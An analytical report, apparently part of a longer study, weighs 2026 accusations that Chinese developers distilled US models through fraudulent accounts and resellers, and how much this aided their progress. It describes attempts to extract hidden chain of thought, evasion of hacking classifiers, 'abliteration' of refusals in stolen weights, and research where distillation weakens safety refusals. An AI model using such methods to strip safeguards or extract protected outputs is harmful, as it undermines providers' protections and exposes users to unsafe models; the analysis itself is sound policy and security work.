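OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, when it announced that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors, had reportedly detected accounts linked to DeepSeek extracting data on a large scale, according to MindStudio's *AI model distillation attacks explained*. Wildeford writes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, made a similar accusation that month. None of them published the underlying records.

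DeepSeek's own report on R1 mentions smaller "distilled" models, but those learned from R1 itself, so the report is not the partial admission that MindStudio, a software vendor, calls it. DeepSeek answered the accusation in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published the company's paper on R1. It said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. If so, DeepSeek's models could have picked up some of ChatGPT's traits without anyone at DeepSeek sending OpenAI a request.

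OpenAI became more specific in a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026. It said that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access U.S. AI models", according to Just Security, a website on national security law. The presence of ChatGPT's answers on web pages would not explain such code. But this is still OpenAI's account of its own evidence, and the memo was partly a lobbying document. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks* reports that the memo also discussed China's construction of power plants and the growth of ChatGPT. At about the same time, Google complained that a single campaign had sent more than 100,000 prompts to its Gemini model. It blamed companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge.

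### What Anthropic found in its records

Anthropic published a much more detailed accusation, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), on 23 February. The company said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's answer. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so none of the three could have signed up as an ordinary customer.

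DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000 exchanges, about 1% of the total. In some, the accounts had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which would be useful for reinforcement learning. In others, they gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to it. They also asked for censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents and party leaders. Few customers other than the developer of a Chinese chatbot would probably want these. The accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns, and Anthropic says it traced them to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

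Moonshot accounted for more than 3.4 million exchanges, mostly on coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents that use tools. Anthropic says that metadata, the information that accompanies a request, matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, unnamed industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

This account evidence is the strongest that any accuser has described, because a series of matches with employees' profiles is unlikely to be a coincidence. However, Anthropic published neither the metadata nor the names, so outsiders can't check how good the matches are.

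MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million exchanges, about four-fifths of the total. Anthropic noticed this campaign while it was still running and compared its timing with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. A developer collecting the best available training data would be expected to switch quickly, but many ordinary customers also switch to a new model on the day it comes out, so the speed of the switch means little without the other evidence. The match with MiniMax's product plans is stronger evidence, although Anthropic did not publish the comparison.

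### Shared accounts and resold answers

Accounts are harder to trace when several customers share them. Chinese developers mostly reach American models through resellers, which run large pools of accounts and pass on their customers' requests. Anthropic says one such network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones.

*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a market of resellers whose customers mostly just want to use the models. These customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, who may pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they use up free trial credits and because some save their customers' exchanges with the model and sell them to Chinese developers as training data.

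Because these records are resold, the figures may be too high or too low. If Anthropic attributes a whole pool of accounts to one developer, it may be counting homework questions from students with no connection to that developer. A developer can also buy a million saved answers without ever sending Anthropic a request, so its name will not appear in Anthropic's logs. Banning the reseller's accounts stops further requests but does not recover the records it has already sold.

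### From 16 million exchanges to 151 million

Anthropic's later figures were far higher. In June 2026, it told US lawmakers in a letter that operators affiliated with Alibaba, the company behind the Qwen models, had carried out the largest known distillation campaign against it. According to Uren, the letter counted 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. On 10 September, the company published Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which accused seven Chinese laboratories. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists them as Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. It gives these totals for four of them, to which the table adds a rough daily average:

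| Company | Exchanges attributed to it | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | June and July | 56,000 |

The two figures for Alibaba cover different periods that overlap by about five weeks. If both are right, at least 122 million exchanges took place after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate. Either the operators sent far more requests after the period covered by Anthropic's complaint, or Anthropic later discovered exchanges it had missed. Both explanations suggest weaknesses in Anthropic's detection of such campaigns in early summer.

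Anthropic has interests both for and against exaggerating the scale of distillation. In a February post, it argued that distillation strengthens the case for restricting exports of AI chips to China, and in its June letter it asked lawmakers to penalise Chinese laboratories. Both arguments are stronger if the reported numbers are large. But a company preparing to list its shares has little reason to exaggerate how many of its answers competitors took before it could stop them.

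Traffic can sometimes reveal a distillation campaign even when the people behind it are unknown. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly three million requests a day, or over 800 each, which very few people could type. Every request also carried the same added instruction, meant to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Moonshot's traffic would have been much harder to spot. Over one ten-day period, it allegedly sent about 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day.

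Those 300,000 requests came from Moonshot's own customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded questions users asked its Kimi models to Claude, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and kept the exchanges for training. Anthropic says DeepSeek did much the same with some users of third-party programming tools. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) adds that some of the forwarded conversations contained sensitive information.

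Forwarding alone does not prove training, because it would also have given Moonshot's customers better answers. Anthropic goes further in Alibaba's case, saying that Claude's reasoning became fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It may have learned this from the requests themselves. Anthropic says Alibaba's staff also used Claude to develop their training systems, and requests for help with training code reveal something about what is being trained.

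### The US agencies' advisory

On 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report, three US agencies made the broadest accusation so far. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They said the Chinese government was likely aware of it, but did not say that Beijing had ordered the campaigns.

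The advisory's entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot only list the American models and the skills that each company allegedly copied, without explaining how the agencies know. The agencies may well have evidence that no company could obtain, such as intercepted messages or human sources. But the advisory may not independently confirm what the companies have said. Anthropic had announced in February that it was sharing technical evidence with the authorities, so the agencies may have relied partly on Anthropic's records.

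Some of the advisory's details cannot be right as written. According to the advisory, DeepSeek copied from a list of models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September. DeepSeek had already released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025.

Later versions explain part of this. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, late enough to use Claude 3.7 and the Gemini 2.5 previews on the list but too early for GPT-5. It released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December, and V3.2 could have used every model listed. So the list is possible if "V3" means the whole V3 family, but then the copying must have continued well past mid-2025.

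The MiniMax entry has a similar problem. It lists Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, as a source for M2, which MiniMax had released in October. MiniMax released an updated M2.1 in December, so the agencies may again have used one name for several versions. The DeepSeek list includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", but OpenAI never released models under those names, and the agencies presumably meant GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a licence that lets anyone train on its outputs.

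These errors look more like careless drafting than fabrication, and none shows that the main accusation is false. But the agencies ask readers to trust evidence they cannot see, and mistakes in the parts readers can check make that harder.

### Did Kimi K3 learn from Fable 5?

One accusation bears directly on recall because it concerns Fable 5, a model its developer had switched off. Moonshot previewed Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. On 22 July, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, and the September advisory repeated that Moonshot had "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data" for this purpose. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on 23 July that the government would consider sanctions when covert distillation amounted to theft, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

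Moonshot denied in July that K3 was the product of distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

Moonshot had little time to train K3 on Fable 5's answers. Fable 5 was on the market for three days in June and returned on 1 July, 15 days before Moonshot previewed K3. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open-weight models, doubts that this was long enough. It was certainly too short to train a large model from scratch on those answers, since pretraining alone usually takes months.

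Fable 5 could still have contributed to the last stage of K3's training. DeepSeek used about 800,000 answers to distil R1. At the average rate in Anthropic's figures, Moonshot could have collected that many in little more than three days, provided it could send all those requests to Fable 5. It would then have had less than two weeks to filter the answers, train on them and test the result. That schedule is tight but possible, especially if Moonshot had everything else ready and had saved some answers in June.

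Anthropic's own report gives the accusation less support than one might expect. It says that only one of its cases, an attempt at distillation, involved a model of Fable's or Mythos's class. According to Infobae, Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities, found its defences harder to get past and turned to the older Opus 4.6, while most of the customer requests Moonshot forwarded went to Opus. If Zhipu's attempt was that one case, Anthropic reported no campaign by Moonshot against Fable 5, although the agencies had said two days earlier that there was a significant one.

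Both could be right if Moonshot bought Fable 5's answers from resellers and the agencies found out some other way. The agencies may also have confused Fable with Opus, or Anthropic may have left a case out of its report at the government's request. On the published evidence, Moonshot probably collected Claude's answers on a large scale in the months before K3's release. The claim that Fable 5's answers in particular went into K3 is much less certain.

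### Attempts to extract hidden reasoning

On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of trying to distill its models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that operators tried to make the models reproduce the chain of thought that OpenAI hides from customers. The operators did not break OpenAI's encryption or enter a database. OpenAI saw a few attempts from 1 July, then about 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and says it had stopped the campaign by 28 July. A wider search found more than 15,000 users sending similar prompts, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*.

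These numbers are tiny compared with Anthropic's, but the experiments with R1's solutions showed that reasoning helps an imitator much more than answers alone. A few thousand complete chains of thought could be a useful training set, though it is unclear whether anyone obtained that many. OpenAI said that the attempts were "not necessarily successful" and, as Tom's Hardware points out, gave no success rate. It also didn't specify which models the operators had targeted.

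OpenAI did not know whether all the operators belonged to one group, and linked only a core cluster of them to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, writes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this link. Anthropic had separately accused Moonshot of recovering Claude's hidden reasoning. Two reports of the same kind of behaviour make each accusation somewhat more credible, although OpenAI's investigators could have read Anthropic's report before they published their own.

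The campaign's two-day peak came more than a week after Moonshot previewed K3, so the reasoning sought on those days could have helped only a later version of K3 or another model. The earlier requests came early enough to help the previewed version, but there were few of them.

In late October, *The Information* reported, citing people with direct knowledge, that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on answers from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, to train Kimi K3.1 Pro and an update of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, none of the three companies had confirmed the report, and nobody had published logs, account records or training data. For now, this is the weakest of the specific accusations. A named accuser risks its reputation if it is wrong, but readers cannot tell who these sources are or what they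 stand to gain.

### What a model's own answers can show

People without access to a company's records can still examine the suspected copy. Users have noticed Chinese models calling themselves Claude, but this is weak evidence of distillation. A language model can reliably identify its developer only if its training included the answer. Recent web pages contain a lot of text written by Claude and many conversations in which an assistant introduces itself as Claude, so any model trained on them will have learned from both. Developers normally add examples that teach a model its proper name. If a model gets its name wrong, its developer may have done this badly.

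If a model trained on Claude's answers is twice as likely to call itself Claude as one trained only on web text, then a model calling itself Claude should raise the estimated chance that its developer distilled Claude from 50% to 67%. A model giving its correct name is also weak evidence that it wasn't distilled from Claude, because a careful developer can delete every mention of Claude from the answers before training on them.

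Comparing many answers is more informative than asking a model for its name. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has analysed K3's answers. The Stack's *Stolen valor* describes research from August that raised suspicions about Moonshot's Kimi models and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. According to Thairath Online, the team behind that research also found notable similarities in K3's results on 90 questions.

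A resemblance between two models can have several causes. K3 might resemble Claude because Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers, because both companies bought similar training data, or because Moonshot used a third model that had itself learned from Claude. To rule out the web as the source, a researcher would need to compare K3 with other models trained on web pages from the same period. To show that K3 had learned from Fable 5, they would need to find traits that Fable 5 has and the older Opus models lack. Even a very close match would not show whether Moonshot got the answers through fraudulent accounts or from someone who had posted them online.

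### Distillation that Chinese researchers have reported themselves

Some of the clearest evidence of distillation comes from Chinese researchers who wrote openly about it. In November 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that using American models to produce training data had spread from university experiments into Chinese industry. Companies were selling software to automate the work and hiring specialists to prepare the data.

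Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* gives examples of Chinese researchers using OpenAI's models to help train others. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, used another OpenAI model to translate and process them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the result. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in several languages. In February 2026, academics and employees of the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to help train small models that coordinate AI agents on programming problems.

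The researchers had no obvious reason to invent this, and anyone can read their papers, which makes the papers better evidence than an accuser's summary of secret records. They show that distilling American models has been a normal research method in China, including at Alibaba, but not that Alibaba trained its flagship Qwen models on millions of fraudulently obtained answers. Some of these projects may not have broken OpenAI's terms, which restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models but allow some exceptions.

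The documents also show that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheap enough for factories. A government programme published in January 2026 explicitly supports the technique but does not instruct companies to use American models. This fits the agencies' claim that Chinese officials probably know what companies are doing, though supporting distillation in general is very different from approving the use of fraudulent accounts.

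### How China and the accused companies reply

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the agencies' advisory on 9 September. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that a spokesperson said the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The article appeared in *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper.

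Chinese officials were more accommodating in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that collecting a model's outputs could amount to intellectual-property theft. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique but was open to acting against proven theft, The Straits Times reports. The Chinese side made no concrete commitments.

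The ministry is right that distillation is common. Anthropic and the US agencies also call it a legitimate technique, but they object to how the Chinese companies allegedly obtained the answers. In its statement, the ministry did not address whether DeepSeek or Moonshot staff were behind particular accounts. Moonshot's denial is hard to assess because the company has not published K3's training data. The Chinese companies could in principle let an independent auditor inspect their training data, and Anthropic could let the same auditor inspect its logs. Neither side is known to have done so, and no court has examined the evidence.

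American companies are also accused of distilling Chinese models. Some probably do, but they often have permission. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows people to train other models on its outputs, whereas Anthropic forbids this use of Claude. Anyone can also download R1's weights without using a false name.

Critics also find it hard to sympathise with companies that built their models on other people's work. When The Decoder reported that Google and OpenAI were complaining about data theft, it added "yes, you read that right". In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This is a fair objection to the companies' indignation, but it doesn't affect whether their factual claims are true.

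The Institute for Law & AI argues that "theft" is the wrong word for distillation, because a distiller never obtains the weights or source code, and copyright does not protect the parts of a model that distillation can reproduce. Training on a model's answers may be only a breach of contract. The methods used to obtain those answers could be more serious. Anthropic says that resellers open accounts with false identities and pay with stolen credit cards, and using stolen cards would be a crime against the cardholders even if distillation itself were lawful.

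## How much of the rivals' progress is due to distillation?

Chinese developers might have built models about as good as their current ones, at about the same time, without copying. If so, preventing distillation would do little to make a recall more effective, because the withdrawn abilities would soon be available elsewhere. If distillation saved the Chinese developers years, a recall would be much more effective for a developer that had protected its model's outputs. Nobody can observe how the rivals would have done without copying, so the evidence is indirect.

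### How far open models trail closed ones

The accused companies publish the weights of most of their best models, so the lag between closed and open-weight models roughly shows how far they are behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several measurements by Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) added its own in July 2026, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

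| Ability | Period or models | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad index of benchmarks | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Broad index of benchmarks | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
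| Following furniture assembly in photos | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

The first two figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. For each day of the 2026 period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test this, Epoch recalculated the index many times with resampled scores and counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations.

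Four months is a low estimate, because an open model can pass this test even if it is probably worse. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag grows to six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, still below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from the previous November. Epoch also found an average gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

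AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models from February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the simulations less weight because it has fewer of them, and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

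Benchmarks may make imitators look better than they are. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, and Epoch reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. But it also notes that private tests can underrate open models, because testers often rent them from outside hosts, which may serve degraded versions.

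The choice of test can change which model ranks higher. In August, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October, Epoch's cyber index put the same model six to seven months behind.

### How much text the rivals collected

Anthropic's accusation of February 2026 involved 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each contained 2,000 tokens of Claude's output, the total would be 32 billion tokens. At $15 per million, they would cost $480,000, or as little as $48,000 with a reseller's 90% discount. If a large model's pretraining uses 15 trillion tokens, Claude's output would equal about 0.2% of that.

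All three inputs are assumptions, and the length of an exchange is the least certain. Nathan Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects) assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is plausible for long coding tasks, and estimates a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. That would be 1% to 2.7% of the same pretraining run and cost up to $6 million. Anthropic later attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, which would come to about 300 billion tokens even at 2,000 tokens each.

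A small share of the tokens can still have a large effect, because fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining. OpenThoughts 3, a public set of reasoning examples from 2025, has about 10 billion tokens, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*. Lambert's team used 20 billion to fine-tune Olmo 3, an open American model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1. By these standards, 32 billion tokens would be a very large fine-tuning set.

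But not all of that text would be useful. Some of it may have come from resellers' other customers, and a request to grade an answer may produce only a score. In February, Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model, but Anthropic has since accused DeepSeek of 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July, 80 times as many.

### Is distillation the core of their development?

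The US agencies that called distillation the core of these companies' strategy inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The inference is weak because a large campaign shows that a company wanted the answers, but not how much worse its models would have been without them. The answers are cheap enough to be worth collecting even for a small improvement.

The NSA, CISA and FBI also say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. At the price assumed above, even 32 billion tokens of that data would add less than a tenth to the figure. The agencies' criticism is stronger if they are counting what American companies spent on building the teacher models.

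Some supporters of a tough response make weaker claims about the effect of distillation than the agencies do. SCSP, a US think tank, wants stronger protection for American models, but its *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* concedes that benchmarks cannot separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation. By its reading of Epoch's index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models grew from about 3 points in January 2025 to about 9 that November. Distillation was evidently not enough to keep the Chinese companies level that year. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* calls for sanctions, but says the benefit of any one campaign is hard to measure from outside.

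Fedasiuk (*How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, 2026) also supports sanctions against companies that commit fraud to get the answers. But he thinks distillation explains less of China's progress than many in Washington would like to believe, and that ending it would "slow, not stop" China. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in how DeepSeek used reinforcement learning.

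Lambert offers a technical argument for the same conclusion. Most of the computing power in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's own attempts, which another model's attempts cannot replace. As developers rely more on this kind of training, copied answers should therefore matter less. The technology writer Ben Thompson disagrees, arguing that companies now distil during reinforcement learning and gain more from doing so. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert replies that models like Fable 5 are too expensive to grade attempts on that scale and would not help much. He also reports that the strongest model is often not the best one to distil from.

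Lambert does think copied answers help a company enter a field where it is far behind, such as advanced physics problems, by giving it a starting point for its own training. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly finds them useful for getting a model to begin reasoning, but "far from being the primary driver of progress". Lambert has an interest in keeping the practice acceptable because he builds open models partly from other models' outputs. But his argument about reinforcement learning does not depend on that interest, and it is supported by DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which improved greatly without any worked solutions.

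Epoch's newsletter has the closest thing to a numerical estimate of the benefit. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. From evidence he calls patchy, Epoch's Anson Ho guesses that distillation lets such companies reach a broad set of abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. The savings can be much larger for a single skill. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, the saving in pretraining was several-fold on science questions and more than a hundredfold on mathematics.

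His guess gives a rough estimate of the delay from losing distillation, assuming that better algorithms still halve the computing power needed about every eight months, as they did until 2023. If distillation cuts the computing power a company needs to a third, a company without it that bought no more chips would wait about 13 months for better algorithms to make up the difference. If the company instead doubled its computing power every year, it would wait about eight months, which would turn a four-month lag into about a year.

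The real delay would probably be shorter, because the company would look for substitutes. It could hire people to write examples, or distill open-weight models such as R1, whose licence allows this. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies more than large ones such as Xiaomi and ByteDance, which have plenty of their own data.

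### What Kimi K3 suggests

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and two new design features that Moonshot says save computing power, according to Dawn. No plausible number of Claude's answers could replace the pretraining of such a model, so Moonshot needed its own data, engineers and many chips, whether or not it used distillation in later stages of training.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, says Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are under US export controls, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Just Security reports that a senior US official has said DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled Nvidia chips. If these claims are true, the chips explain some of the progress that Washington might otherwise attribute to distillation. But the chips would also have made distillation more effective, because they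 help a company train a stronger base model, which learns more from the same answers.

Chips alone cannot explain the rivals' progress, at least for Moonshot's earlier models. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, compared with a speculative 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, about 11 times as many. Yet less than six months after GPT-5, K2.5 scored within two points of it on Epoch's index. At the historical rate, better algorithms would have reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 1.6 in that time. Distillation could explain much of the remaining factor of seven, but so could Moonshot's own inventions, tuning to benchmarks or an error in the estimate for GPT-5.

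Another clue is that K3 trails the leading American models by much more on cyberattack tests than on general benchmarks. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning flaws in Chrome into working attacks. K3 scored 32.2%, while the American models averaged 76.2% with their safeguards switched off. In the 32-step network attack, K3 completed an average of 17 steps, while the American models averaged 28.5.

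The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain this pattern. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a company that trained on Claude's answers would get many examples of ordinary programming but few of attacks. However, Moonshot may instead have put little effort into its model's hacking abilities. Z.ai shows how much that effort can achieve. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2 with much stronger hacking abilities, and said it had used the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training".

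Post-training covers everything after pretraining, so those gains could have come from Z.ai's own reinforcement learning, from copied answers or from both. Anthropic accuses Z.ai of trying to extract Fable's hacking abilities, so GLM-5.3 is not a clear example of progress without copying.

### Learning from a model's existence

Competitors can learn from a new model's launch without querying the model, because the launch shows that an ability is achievable and often roughly how. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which showed that training a model to reason at length greatly improved its results. DeepSeek published R1 four months later. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, no open-weight model matched GPT-4 until more than a year after its release. One likely reason for the difference is that GPT-4 required an enormous pretraining run, while DeepSeek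 could apply the new training to a base model it was already building.

OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of distilling its models in this period, so R1 may also owe something to copying. Protein research has a clearer example of catching up without distillation. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information about it. Epoch AI compares such cases to the four-minute mile, which several runners managed soon after the first runner showed it was possible.

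A company that knows what to aim for avoids spending money on approaches that fail, but it still has to work out the details and train the model. Epoch assumes the training run alone would take about three months. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests they cannot work out everything they need from their competitors' products.

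No recall can undo this kind of spread. If OpenAI had withdrawn o1-preview a day after launch, or had protected the model's answers better, DeepSeek would still have known that training a model to reason was worth the investment.

### Which studies could separate the causes

The most direct test would be to train two copies of one base model with the same computing power, one with a closed model's answers and one without. Researchers could then train both further with reinforcement learning and measure how much of the difference remained. Lippmann and Yang made similar comparisons using small models and fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning. Nobody has published such a comparison for a leading model, and it would probably cost millions of dollars.

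Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size while using a sixth as many training tokens. Its developers used distillation but also made other improvements, so Epoch treats the sixfold reduction as an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

Providers' safeguards could allow a cheaper test. If a provider blocks answers on one subject but not on another, companies that distil its model should be further behind on the blocked subject, while companies that do not distil it should show no such difference. K3's poor hacking results fit the first prediction, but AISI and CAISI did not set out to test it, and nobody has published the comparison with companies that do not distil. Researchers could also check whether a rival's progress slows after a provider bans its accounts, but a slowdown would be hard to see at present because resellers replace banned accounts within hours.

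The best evidence about K3 would come from inspecting its training data and repeating the later stages of training without Claude's answers, which only Moonshot can make possible.

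## What does a copy keep, and what does it lose?

Kimi K3 is a separate model with its own weights, whatever Claude's answers contributed to it, and it does some things much worse than Claude. A thief who copied Claude's weights would have Claude itself. How much of Claude would remain available after a recall therefore depends on whether someone had stolen its weights or only trained another model on its answers.

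### What a thief gets

Stolen weights contain every ability the model has, including those the developer's API blocks. In the July 2026 tests of K3, the leading American models ran without the external safeguards that apply to ordinary customers, so their results indicate how much a thief would gain. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that these models ran code of their choice on the target, the most serious outcome in the test, in an average of 20 out of 41 tasks.

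A thief can leave out the classifiers and monitoring, because they are separate programs that run alongside the model. Refusals are trained into the weights, so they come with the stolen files, but whoever holds the weights can remove them. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point, gives the common name for this as "abliteration", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration".

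A stolen model doesn't get the developer's later improvements. It stays as it was on the day of the theft unless the thief trains it further.

### Does distillation remove safeguards?

In its February 2026 post, Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards", and then, more cautiously, that they are "unlikely to retain" them. In a White House memo that April, Michael Kratsios made the stronger claim that foreign actors strip out safety protocols during distillation, according to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*. Anthropic gave no test results, and The Decoder reported none from the memo.

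The claim is clearly right about external classifiers, because they are not part of Claude and a student model cannot learn them from Claude's answers. At most, the distiller finds out which requests they block.

A model trained on enough of another model's refusals will learn to refuse too. But a company that wants a better programming model has little reason to keep refusals in its training data, and it probably receives few. Anthropic says the distillation campaigns it detected targeted coding, tool use and reasoning, which Claude seldom has reason to refuse.

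The student model's developer can also add its own refusals and filters. Distillation does not always produce unsafe models. If it did, the smaller models that leading laboratories distil from their own larger ones would be unsafe too.

Experimental evidence indicates that distillation can weaken refusals a student model already has. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled larger models into smaller ones from the same families, using about 15,000 harmless instructions. Both teachers and students had been through safety training. After distillation, the Llama student's compliance with the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, rose from 12% to 40%, and the Qwen student's rose from 18% to 31%. On SORRY-Bench, another test set, the Gemma student's compliance rose from 16% to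 51%.

However, the researchers also trained the students on the same instructions without a teacher. Qwen then complied with 32% of the requests and Gemma with 53%, slightly more than after distillation. Only Llama complied with far fewer requests without a teacher, at 23%. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from further training, with or without a teacher. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) suggests that this happens because safety training often adds only a fragile "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. In its experiments, even students trained on a fairly safe teacher's responses became less safe.

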